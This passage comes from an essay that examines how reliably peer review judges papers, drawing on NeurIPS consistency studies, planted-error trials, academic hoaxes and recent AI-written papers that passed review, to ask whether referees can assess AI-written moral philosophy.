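Suppose eight referees raise 27 issues, of which 22 are each raised by only one referee and three by exactly two. The estimated total, including issues no referee raised, is 27 + 7/8 × (22 × 21) ÷ (2 × 4), or about 78. A referee who raised five issues would have covered about 6% of that total. The real figures were similar. The median paper had an estimated 90 issues. On average, one referee raised 6.4% of the total, a committee of three or four raised 18.1%, and both committees together raised 30.9%.

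This does not mean that a referee misses 94% of a paper's flaws, because the points include praise and minor requests as well as criticisms, and a question about a software setting counts as much as a broken proof. Whenever the model failed to match two referees' versions of the same point, it counted them as two issues, each raised by one referee, which also inflates the estimated total.

In a direct comparison of the two committees, 34.3% of the points that referees made had a match in the other committee's reviews, and only 11.9% had an exact equivalent. General evaluations, such as that the work looked incremental, matched more often (40.4%) than concrete points that a reader could check against the paper (30.9%).

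The overlap may be higher for ordinary submissions. The 298 papers seem to be the 302 that at least one committee accepted, minus the four that the organisers rejected for fatal flaws. If so, the committees had disagreed on about two thirds of them, and the sample leaves out the papers that both committees rejected, some of which presumably had obvious faults.

Some of the criticisms also appeared to be wrong. For 101 of the papers, the model compared the referees' points with the text of the paper. To mark a point as refuted, it had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper that contradicted the point, and a program checked that the quotation was real. Of the 5,527 concrete points it judged, the model marked 18.2% as refuted and 34.1% as confirmed, and it found the evidence for the rest partial or unclear. One referee was surprised that a paper did not mention a particular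 earlier study, but the paper discussed that study by name.

The referees' true error rate could be lower or higher than 18.2%. Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers, which the authors could revise after acceptance. Of all the refuted points, 89.1% assumed that something was missing from the paper, and authors add missing material when a referee complains. The referee who looked for the earlier study may therefore have been right about the version they read. But 18.2% could also be too low, because the model left doubtful cases undecided and some of those criticisms may have been mistaken. When Liu and colleagues tested the model on 50 cases with known answers, it got 48 right, but all 50 were about omissions, so the test is weak evidence of how well it handles subtler criticisms.

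Whether an area chair's written decision included a criticism depended mostly on how many referees had raised it. The decisions included 5.7% of the issues that one referee raised, 27.1% of those that two raised, and 56.5% of those that three or more raised. Whether the model had confirmed or refuted an issue made no visible difference. This last result is weaker than it looks, because a chair who repeated a valid criticism of the submission would appear to have repeated a mistake if the authors later fixed the problem. Agreement between the committees was not a sign of correctness either, since the model refuted issues raised by both about as often as it refuted other issues.

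The decisive objection to a moral argument may well occur to only one referee. At NeurIPS, such an objection would have had roughly a one in eighteen chance of appearing in the chair's decision. Chairs may have weighed points they did not write down, and a fatal objection would probably have a better chance than a typical one. But an editor who looks for agreement between reports will tend to discount a point that only one of them raises.

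### Errors planted in medical papers

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a NeurIPS paper. Medical researchers have avoided this problem by planting errors in papers and counting how many the referees find.

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper already accepted by the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's referees. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two weaknesses each. The researchers also varied whether referees knew the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports, but neither made a significant difference to how many weaknesses they found. Referees who did not know the authors' names did, however, have about half the odds of recommending rejection. That estimate is uncertain enough that the difference could just about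 be chance. If the difference is real, something other than the number of weaknesses referees found influenced their recommendations.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a larger trial at the same journal. They randomly assigned 607 referees to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them all the same three papers over the course of the study. In an earlier report on the trial, Schroter and colleagues said these were published papers with the authors' names removed. They had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review, between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper.

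On average the referees found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may improve error detection slightly.

An editor usually has more than one report, which helps. If each referee independently had the 29% chance of finding each major error reported in the first paper, two referees would find about half of the errors and three would find about 64%. The true figures are probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot, and a third referee who looks in the same places as the first two adds little.

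Referees most often noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Finding the error may have led referees to recommend rejection. Or referees who already disliked the paper may have looked harder for faults, or written more of them down.

The counts may understate what referees noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a referee from one of the *BMJ*'s eight-error tests recalled telling the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three and offering more. That referee reached a sensible verdict but scored at most three out of eight. This explanation works less well for the referees who did not recommend rejection, because they found fewer errors and would have let a badly flawed paper through. Referees also seem to do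 no better with errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real clinical trials.

Medical referees have an advantage over philosophers because textbooks list the standard ways a trial can go wrong. Moral philosophers have a shorter list of agreed errors, such as a word that changes its meaning between premise and conclusion. Someone could easily plant a few of these in a published article and send it to referees, but nobody seems to have done it. Referees also have to recognise good new reasons. A philosopher who caught every planted fallacy might still miss such a reason, and good new reasons are much harder to plant.

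### Published papers under new names

Planted errors test whether referees let bad work through. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published an experiment on whether referees reject good work. They took twelve articles that well-regarded psychology journals had published, replaced the authors' names and prestigious affiliations with invented, obscure ones, and resubmitted each one to the journal that had printed it.

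Lorig (2026), who proposes abolishing journals in *Publishing Without Journals*, calls this the classic demonstration that refereeing is unreliable. Of the 38 editors and referees who handled the papers, only three noticed that the work had already been published. Nine papers went on to review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method.

For each of the eight articles, it seems that either the second referees found fault with sound work or the first referees had approved work with serious flaws. Peters and Ceci had no independent assessment of the articles, so they could not show which verdict was right, though critics of peer review usually assume that the rejections were the mistake. The *BMJ* trials suggest that the first referees could easily have missed a good deal.

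Eight rejections out of nine is high even for an unreliable process. At NeurIPS, each set of committees rejected about half of the other's choices. At that rate, eight or more rejections out of nine would happen only about 2% of the time. The psychology journals were more selective, rejecting about 80% of what they received, so they would have rejected about seven of the nine if they had chosen at random. The referees may therefore simply have been very inconsistent. But these journals told referees who the authors were, so the referees may also have been harsher on people they had never heard of. Sending some of the articles back with invented names but famous universities would have helped to separate the two explanations. The experiment shows that the same text can fare very differently the second time, but the sample was small and came from one discipline more than forty years ago.

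Levy says a 1994 article by Joshua Gans and George Shepherd repeated this experiment with similar results, but Gans and Shepherd asked prominent economists about papers that journals had rejected, and did not resubmit anything. The economists' stories show that journals have rejected work that later became famous, but not how often.

### The hoaxes

To test editors and referees, hoaxers have submitted papers that they considered worthless. If the hoaxers were right, these papers were competent human-written pastiche, and the results should give some idea of how often pastiche gets through peer review.

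The best-known hoax is by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. In 1996 he submitted an article to *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, arguing that modern physics had undermined the idea of a reality independent of human beings and offered tools for a politics of liberation. After the journal published it, he announced that he had filled it with nonsense. *Social Text* did not use outside referees at the time, so the hoax is evidence about its editors, not about peer review. Sokal had submitted the article under his own name, so the editors could reasonably assume that a professor of physics had got the physics right, and they had no referee who could tell them otherwise.

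In 2016 two French philosophers of science, Anouk Barberousse and Philippe Huneman, revealed a similar hoax in philosophy. Under the invented name Benedetta Tripodi, they had written a deliberately meaningless paper in the style of the philosopher Alain Badiou. *Badiou Studies*, a small journal devoted to his work, published it. This hoax is closer to the problem of AI-written philosophy, since the paper imitated a philosophical style and had no famous name attached. But one paper at one specialist journal is very little evidence of what a general ethics journal would have done.

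The "grievance studies" hoax of 2017–18 was much larger. Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian submitted papers under fictitious names to refereed journals in fields such as gender studies, fat studies and feminist philosophy. By their own count, they had written 20 papers when press attention forced them to stop. Journals had accepted seven, seven were still under consideration, and they had given up on the other six.

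Seven out of 20 is 35%, or 54% excluding the papers without a final decision. Neither figure is the chance that a given journal would accept a hoax, because the hoaxers could send a rejected paper to another journal. A paper with a 15% chance at each journal would have a 39% chance of getting into at least one of three. As Levy points out, most of the submissions failed, including all the early ones. The hoaxers did better after they turned to less prestigious journals, revised their papers extensively in response to referees, or made up data.

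Each of those changes makes the result harder to interpret. Referees generally have to trust authors about data, so a paper with invented results tests how well they detect fraud more than how well they detect empty argument. And a paper may no longer be empty after its authors have repeatedly improved it on the advice of specialists. Levy thinks the accepted papers were not obviously unworthy of the journals that took them, and that some arguably contributed ideas. He also says the hoaxers misdescribed some of their work. For example, they advertised one paper as a feminist rewriting of a chapter of *Mein Kampf*, but it followed the chapter's structure, not its content. Nobody outside the project had confirmed before submission that the papers were worthless, so the claim that seven worthless papers were accepted rested partly on the hoaxers' own judgment.

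The most serious weakness of all three hoaxes is that they had no controls. Testing whether a journal's referees can tell pastiche from serious work requires sending them both, ideally matched for topic, length and polish. If the journal accepts 35% of the hoaxes, its referees are making a useful though imperfect distinction if they accept 80% of the sincere papers, but they cannot tell the difference if they accept only 35% of those too. The hoaxers also wanted to show that particular fields had especially low standards, which required trying comparable papers on journals in other fields. Few people would conclude that medicine as a whole is a sham because referees at the *BMJ* missed most of the major errors in the papers they were given.

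The hoaxes do show that some editors, and in the largest hoax some referees, have approved papers whose authors did not believe them. Sincerity is evidently hard to detect from the text. This may not matter, because an insincere author can still produce a good argument.

### Levy's defence of charitable reading

Levy denies that the editors and referees who fell for the hoaxes had necessarily failed in their duties. He points out that every argument has gaps, and a referee can treat a gap as a fatal flaw, as a problem for the author to fix, or as something the author reasonably left aside. The choice depends on how charitably the referee reads, meaning how far they trust the text to be coherent and worth the effort. The choice between rejecting a paper and requesting revisions is often close, so a small difference in charity can decide it.

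One of Levy's examples is a sentence about dialectic and class struggle by the French Marxist Étienne Balibar. Gerry Cohen, who had read a great deal of such work and lost patience with it, gave the sentence as an example of something nobody could clarify. Harry Frankfurt then restated it in plain English as the claim that dialectical explanations are especially good at showing how class struggle has shaped history. Frankfurt probably knew less about this kind of Marxism than Cohen did, and Levy thinks Frankfurt succeeded because he was more willing to try.

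No referee can read every submission as patiently as a scholar reads Kant, so Levy thinks it is rational to read more charitably when there is evidence that a submission deserves it. That evidence can come from the text, such as clear writing and familiarity with the literature, or from outside it, such as the author's record or the journal that published the work. Levy calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that good evidence for a claim exists. He says he has never read Jason Stanley's book *Knowledge and Practical Interests* but is very confident that it is excellent, given its publisher, its author and the attention it has received. The book grew out of a paper that three of the four most prestigious philosophy journals had rejected. Levy does not count those rejections as clear mistakes, because the referees had none of this later evidence.

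Levy goes further and holds that a paper's quality depends partly on context. A paper that starts a fruitful debate gets some of its value from that debate, and another paper might have started one if a prominent philosopher had happened to reply to it. This view also explains why Peters and Ceci's results don't trouble him. A published article by a known author gives referees different evidence than the same text from a stranger, and on his view the two may even differ in quality.

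The argument about evidence is persuasive about how busy people should decide what to read, but less convincing about serious flaws of method. A referee who doesn't recognize an author's name may be justified in checking a statistical analysis more carefully, but the name cannot make the analysis wrong. Levy concedes that his claims are probably somewhat less true of formal and deductive arguments. The same should hold for the deductive parts of a moral argument, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on who made the argument.

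Levy advises referees not to become more suspicious in response to hoaxes. A reader hunting for bad faith can find signs of it in almost any text, since they could take a complicated sentence for parody or a simple one for a trap. Each apparent sign then seems to justify more suspicion, and authors with surprising or politically contentious conclusions will suffer most. He judges that this would do more harm than an occasional successful hoax.

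### When nobody may have meant the text

Levy acknowledges that his advice depends on hoaxes being rare. He expects that if deliberate bullshit saturated journal submissions, referees would become more suspicious and research would suffer. AI-written essays are not deliberate bullshit, and some may be good, but they could become more common than hoaxes ever were, and they remove one of the reasons referees had to read charitably.

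Referees can miss a lack of commitment from the author. On Levy's account, philosophers need not believe the conclusions they publish. William Lycan wrote a paper defending the view that the mind is a non-physical substance while admitting that he did not accept it. But anyone who submits a paper implies at least that it is worth reading and that its conclusion can reasonably be held to follow from premises that are reasonable or widely accepted. Readers may treat this commitment as evidence and work harder on the paper because of it. A language model can produce the same confident sentences with or without anything like a judgement behind them. A person who submits the model's essay restores some of the commitment, but only to the extent that they have worked through the argument themselves.

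A charitable referee looks for the best argument the words will support and, where the text has a gap, trusts that the author has an answer. Looking for the best argument is still worthwhile when nobody meant the text, because a reason can be good whatever produced the text, but trusting that there is an unstated answer is much harder to justify.

Suppose the argument in the essay on promises is that a promise to a dying friend binds less tightly because the dead cannot release anyone from a promise. This is puzzling, because having no one to release you might seem to bind you more tightly. A charitable referee could supply the missing premise, perhaps that a promise gets some of its force from the other person's power to insist on it or waive it, and loses that force when nobody holds that power. If a specialist on promising had written the essay, the referee could reasonably guess that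 the author had a premise like this in mind and could defend it. If an AI wrote the essay, there is less reason to think that anyone had worked the premise out. The premise might still be good, but the referee would have contributed it and given the essay the credit.

One of Levy's examples shows how easily this happens. Psychologists who study bullshit have used the sentence "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", a random assembly of buzzwords. Levy says it is not very hard to interpret, and suggests it could be about how our perception of non-representational art changes once we grasp a meaning hidden in it. That thought is sensible, but Levy supplied it, and his skill at finding it is no evidence that the sentence contained it. A referee who reads fluent AI prose the same way will find sensible thoughts there too.

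A referee can guard against this without distrusting every footnote. If the argument works only with a premise the referee has supplied, the referee can ask the author to add the premise to the text and then judge the revised essay. This is good practice with human authors too, though skipping it is less risky with them.

Levy's point about evidence from outside the text also applies to AI systems. If specialists had checked a few hundred of a system's earlier arguments and found that 2% held up, a referee would have good reason to read its next argument less generously than if 40% had. Under blinded refereeing, the referee sees neither that record nor the author's name.

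## AI-written papers that passed machine-learning review

Since 2025, referees at machine-learning venues have approved several papers that AI systems wrote with little or no human help. In the best-documented case, the developers published some of the reviews, the number of drafts they discarded and the errors they found afterwards, so readers can compare the referees' verdict with the results of a closer inspection.

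### How The AI Scientist-v2 produced its papers

The AI Scientist is a program that uses several commercial language models to carry out a whole research project, from finding a question to writing the paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the version whose papers went to human referees.

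The program first generates research ideas, each written up like a short grant proposal, and searches a database of academic papers to see whether anyone has already published them. It then writes and runs code to test an idea. If the code crashes, the program records the error and may try to repair it. If the code works, a model that can read images checks the graphs for faults such as missing labels. The program develops several versions of the experiment in parallel, and a language model picks the most promising one to continue with. The experiments go through four stages: building a basic prototype, tuning it, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which of them matter. Finally, the program writes the paper, checks the figures against their captions and adjusts the text to the page limit.

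Nobody at Sakana edited the code, results or text of the submitted papers, but people made important choices before and after each run. They chose the venue and gave the program its theme. They decided which ideas to pursue, ran the program several times on each, and picked the best manuscript. For one of the papers they also asked for ideas about practical fields such as agriculture, and chose an idea that suited a dataset of crop pests they had found. Yamada and colleagues recall about 40 ideas in total, but Lu and colleagues later gave higher figures:

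| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiments run | Complete write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (the one referees approved) | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25, shared with the previous paper | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The team submitted one write-up from each row, so the successful paper was their favourite of 24. Lu and colleagues argue that this selection only saved money, because the program would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with many worse ones. That is a fair defence of the claim that AI wrote the papers, but the team also did some of the referees' work. Before submitting anything, team members checked whether the code ran, whether the experiment tested the hypothesis, and whether the citations and figures were in order. The referees scored only three of the 37 write-ups, chosen after these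 checks, so there is no way to tell how the other 34 would have done.

### The ICLR workshop test

Sakana submitted the three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which is about deep-learning methods that disappoint in practice. As a workshop, it was much easier to get into than the main conference. The workshop's organisers and the conference's leaders agreed to the experiment. Referees knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers.

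One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions and above the usual threshold for acceptance. The other two papers fell short. Sakana withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled whether venues should publish AI-written work. Calling the paper "accepted" slightly overstates the result. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers skipped the final meta-review because they knew about the withdrawal. They could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage, but they told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

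The paper was about training neural networks to combine familiar elements in new ways. It tested a training penalty for sharp changes in the network's representation of a sequence from one symbol to the next. In tests on arithmetic expressions, the penalty did not help and sometimes made the network worse. The workshop was meant for negative results like this one.

The team then reviewed all three papers as if for ICLR's main conference and judged none good enough. They considered the successful paper borderline even for the workshop. It credited the LSTM, the type of network it used, to a 2016 textbook instead of to the researchers who introduced it in 1997, and one of its figures contradicted its text. The most serious fault was in the code, which generated training and test examples at random without checking for duplicates, so about 57% of the test examples were also in the training data.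 This overlap makes the experiment poor evidence for the paper's conclusion about how networks handle new expressions, though the conclusion may still be right.

Sakana had permission to publish two of the three reviews. Neither mentions the duplicated examples, which would be very hard to notice without looking at the code. But the referees could have noticed another problem from the text alone. The paper described its penalty so unclearly that readers might think it applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory of the sequence), when it actually applied to the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each symbol). The referee who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake when summarising it, yet reported being confident in the review. The same referee found two of the paper's main arguments disconnected, but added, "I can infer the authors intentions". This charitable reading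 is hard to justify when there may have been no intentions to infer. The second referee gave a 6 and chose a confidence level meaning they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

In March 2026, *Nature* published Lu and colleagues' full account of the project. The human researchers wrote this article, so it is not an example of *Nature* accepting an AI-written paper. They repeat that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard, and add that the program writes better papers when it uses newer language models. They measured this improvement with their own automated reviewer, which matches conference decisions about as well as one NeurIPS committee matches another.

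### What one success in three can show

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Suppose that a weak paper has only a 30% chance there. The chance that referees reject three such papers is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance that they accept at least one is 1 − 0.343 = 0.657, or about 66%. A team that submitted three weak papers would therefore have a success to announce about two times in three. (This assumes that the verdicts are independent, which is reasonable if different referees read each paper.)

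Exactly one acceptance is the most likely result for three papers that weak, with a probability of 44%. For three papers with a 70% chance of acceptance each, like the workshop's average submission, the probability is only 19%. If anything, the result suggests that the program's papers were worse than the workshop's average. But three papers are too few to settle the question, since one acceptance out of three is statistically compatible with any success rate from about 1% to about 90%.

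Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the program could produce at least one paper that survived peer review, and they left the question of how often it could do so for future work. One acceptance answers their question. It also shows that a fully AI-written paper can get past referees who know that such papers are among the submissions. But it is very little evidence about whether the program's next paper would be good.

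A moderately larger test would have been much more informative. If Sakana had submitted 12 weak papers, each with a 30% chance of acceptance, seven or more would have been accepted only 4% of the time. If each paper had a 70% chance, that would have happened 88% of the time. Sakana submitted only three after discussions with the organisers, to avoid overburdening the referees.

### Zochi and Agents4Science

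A few months later, ACL, the most prestigious conference in language processing, accepted an AI system's paper into its main proceedings. The system was Zochi, made by a company called Intology, and the paper was about security weaknesses in language models. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about a fifth. Intology's announcement, posted on the forum LessWrong as *zochi publishes a paper*, reports a meta-review score that placed the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions.

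Intology said Zochi was the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a conference of that rank. By its own account, people helped a good deal. They gave Zochi the general research area, made the figures, and fixed formatting and minor writing errors. Before submission, they reviewed the paper internally several times and verified all the results and code, and they later wrote the replies to the referees. An earlier version had already been reviewed at an ICLR workshop.

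The acceptance is better evidence than Sakana's that the finished paper was good, because ACL is much more selective and Intology submitted only one paper. It is weaker evidence about what the system can do by itself, because somebody who verified all the code might well have caught a fault like the duplicated test examples in Sakana's paper, and the ACL referees would never have known. Intology also had a product to promote and did not reveal how many other papers Zochi had written.

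Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, took the opposite approach and required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), reports that the conference received 253 complete papers. Three language models scored them all, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. Everyone involved knew that AI had led the work, and there were no human-led papers for comparison, so acceptance there means something quite different from acceptance at ACL.

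The conference is more useful for learning about human help, because authors had to declare how much of the work AI did at each stage. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers tended to involve people more, but the evidence is thin. These figures work out to acceptance rates of about 12% for the almost wholly AI-made papers and 21% for the others, and with so few papers a gap of that size could easily be chance. Papers in which AI did at least half of the work at every stage made up nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of acceptances (55.3%).

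The organisers' software also searched the web for every reference. Only about 44% of the submissions had no suspicious references. Some of the human experts who read the best papers judged the research technically correct but uncreative.

### The cases of 2026

The newest acceptance resembles Zochi's. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), published in October, describes a system that helped extend a method for training neural networks. The resulting paper earned a talk at ALIFE 2026, the main conference on artificial life. The researchers submitted it only after thorough checking and editing, and they describe the system as a tool and themselves as responsible for the paper. AI-assisted research has now passed main-conference review, but neither this case nor Zochi's shows how unchecked output would fare.

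Developers of more autonomous systems have reported much higher success rates, but from AI reviewers rather than human referees. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that AI reviewers gave 72.1% of the papers by the system of that name scores that met a high standard for acceptance, and on average scored the system's papers higher than papers that ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025 had accepted. The system started from papers already accepted by those conferences, which spared it much of the work of finding a worthwhile problem. Less capable systems do badly even with automated reviewers. In *MLReplicate* (2026), an automated review process accepted ten of 37 papers by several autonomous systems, and no system averaged more than 2 out of 4.

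Experts who know a problem well can be far harsher. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents worked on two open-ended research projects that people had already completed, and an author of each original paper reviewed the result. The reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Both complained that the experiments were poorly motivated, that nothing was new, and that the writing was so dense they struggled to work out what the agents had found. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers may have been severe because they knew they were reading AI output on their own subject. But they had also already thought hard about the same question, unlike most referees.

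Some papers with obvious signs of careless AI use pass review outside of deliberate experiments. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found about 300 papers with nonexistent references at ACL's conferences. More than 100 of them were accepted at EMNLP 2025, either in the main conference or in its second tier of published papers. An invented reference shows that neither the authors nor the referees looked it up, but it does not prove that AI wrote the rest of the paper or that the results are wrong.

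### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Acceptance rates don't show whether referees judge AI-written work correctly. Two studies from 2025 tested this more directly, and both examined novelty, the quality for which referees had given AI the most credit. In an earlier experiment, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had asked experts to rate research proposals about language models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and the experts rated the AI proposals as more novel than the human ones.

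Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had people carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea, 24 of them by AI and 19 by humans. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of ten:

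| | AI ideas as proposals | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Once referees could see how the ideas had turned out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and their original lead disappeared. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance, so the study does not show that the human ideas were better.

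Referees of the proposals often gave them the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if its experiments succeeded, but admitted that the method might not work at all. Referees of the finished projects could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that few referees of the proposals had mentioned. Some AI proposals impressed referees by promising studies with human participants, and in six projects the researchers replaced these with automatic tests. Leaving those six out did not change the result. Referees also rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so the AI ideas did not get noticeably worse treatment.

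The fall in novelty scores is the most surprising result. A failed experiment doesn't make an idea less new, so if referees had been measuring novelty alone, the scores should have stayed about the same, as they did for the human ideas. Perhaps the first referees treated exciting proposals as novel ones, or perhaps the detailed methods in the full papers helped the second group recognise what was familiar. In either case, the novelty that referees saw in the AI proposals came partly from how the proposals were written.

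All the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and were about prompting language models. Current systems may well produce better ideas. The lesson about referees will probably hold for longer, because it depends on how experts read a promising proposal before anyone has tested it.

### Old ideas in new words

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested the novelty of 50 AI-written research documents by telling 13 experts to assume that each one was copied and to look for the source. The documents were 36 new proposals made with Si's program, four examples that Si's team had published, and ten papers by the first version of The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier papers without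 credit.

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the supposed sources' authors to check. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The total rises to 18, or 36%, if cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors are included. Plagiarism was no less common in work that the developers had chosen to showcase, with two of Si's four examples and three of the ten AI Scientist papers among the confirmed cases.

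One of Si's examples proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". A published paper had already described the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". The referees in Si's original study, who were rating novelty and feasibility, did not notice. Nothing in the proposal's wording would have led them to the earlier paper unless they already knew it.

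Software was not much help in detecting copied ideas. Both Si's program and The AI Scientist compare their ideas with published papers, but Si's discards only about 1% of its proposals as a result. To test detection software on cases with known sources, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model rewrite published papers as new proposals. GPT-4o recognised 89% of the copies when it was given the original, but only 68.5% when it had to search for it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies they tested. Recognising the resemblance is fairly easy once someone has found the source, so the hard part for a referee is finding it.

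The 24% figure needs some caution. People who set out to find copying tend to find it, and in four cases the authors whom the experts consulted lowered the experts' score by at least two points. Those authors may also have been quick to see their own work in someone else's. Most importantly, the experts did not examine any human proposals in the same way. Researchers often reinvent or recombine earlier methods without realising it, so nobody knows how much higher the rate is for AI. The experts also judged 16 of the 50 documents to be mostly or completely original.

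For a reader who wants insight, however, it makes no difference whether the system copied an idea or arrived at it independently, because informed readers already knew it. Si and colleagues found that ideas could look better than they were, and Gupta and Pruthi found that they could also look newer.

### Why machine learning is the easier case

Most of these discoveries were possible because machine-learning research includes code that other people can run. Sakana's team found the duplicated test examples by examining the code. Si's researchers spent more than 4,000 hours turning proposals into experiments. Referees rarely have time for this, and those who reviewed Si's finished projects typically spent 45 minutes on each. But anyone who doubts a result can rerun the code later, which can show that the result does not hold, though not whether it is interesting.

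Some of these checks would work just as well on the essay on promises. An editor could look up its references, and a specialist told to assume that the argument was old could search for an article that had made it in different words. But moral philosophy has no equivalent of carrying out the idea. When a referee said that a proposal would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, somebody could run the experiments and find out. A referee who says that the essay would be important if its main premise were true also has to judge the premise, because no experiment can settle it.

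## AI-written philosophy before editors, referees and expert readers

No philosophy journal seems to have run a test like Sakana's, in which referees knew that some papers might be AI-written but not which ones. The best-documented case in philosophy is an article that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published knowing that Claude had written most of it.

### The experiment at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

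*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published the article in summer 2026. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis. He compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of Claude's prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts.

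The journal lists Goldstein as the only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), adds that Goldstein included a report on how he and Claude worked. Jason Brennan, the journal's editor-in-chief, explained in an email that Claude is not a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI authors.

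Svensson calls the article entirely AI-written, which leaves out much of what Goldstein did. Goldstein's contribution matters in judging whether AI can produce insight. Suppose a philosopher tells Claude to defend the view that a promise to a dying friend binds less tightly than a promise to a stranger, and Claude finds a good reason for it that specialists had overlooked. The insight would be Claude's, even though the philosopher chose the thesis. If the philosopher supplied the reason too, Claude would have contributed only competent writing. A journal that accepts the finished essay has judged the joint product, so its acceptance doesn't show who supplied the reason.

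Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that Goldstein and Brennan both described the publication as an experiment. The journal knew how the article had come about, so it was not a blinded test of AI-written philosophy. That knowledge could make an editor stricter, or more lenient towards an article that was bound to start a debate. Hiding Claude's part from the referees would not have been enough to fix this, because they would still have been assessing a single article that an experienced philosopher had corrected and judged fit to submit, with no weaker AI-written articles to reject and no human-written ones for comparison. The case shows that a philosopher working closely with Claude can produce something a selective journal will print, but not how often Claude's work would deserve that or how often referees would be right about it.

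Later in August, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, shared the new policy, which starts from the premise that academic journals both spread new knowledge and identify and credential talented researchers. According to the policy, there are many other ways to share knowledge but few to credential researchers. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that *Ethics* also refuses AI-authored work, but for a different reason, which is that AI tools cannot take responsibility.

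The credentialing argument doesn't depend on the quality of the article. If a hiring committee treats a publication in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* as a sign of a philosopher's ability, a brilliant article by Claude would mislead it more than a mediocre one, since the committee would credit the listed author with more talent. So the ban isn't evidence that the editors had come to regret their judgement of Goldstein's article. It does mean that the journal will no longer approve AI-written arguments, however good, so people who want them vetted will have to find referees elsewhere.

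Goldstein cares more about the other function. According to Svensson, Goldstein's goal is to discover new and important truths, and he thinks that philosophers discover more of them when they use AI well. One could accept this and still support the ban, by arguing that AI-written work should appear somewhere that doesn't affect anyone's career. But journals may not be able to separate the two functions easily. Philosophers referee without pay, partly because they need others to referee their own work, and they may not do the same for a venue that offered nobody a credential.

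Goldstein's blog post about the article drew more than 340 comments. Svensson reports that many critics found the article wordy, complicated and clumsy, and remarks that this is hardly a new problem in philosophy. These readers knew that Claude had written it, so some may have been looking for faults they associate with AI. The complaints are also mostly about the prose, not about whether the article contains an insight.

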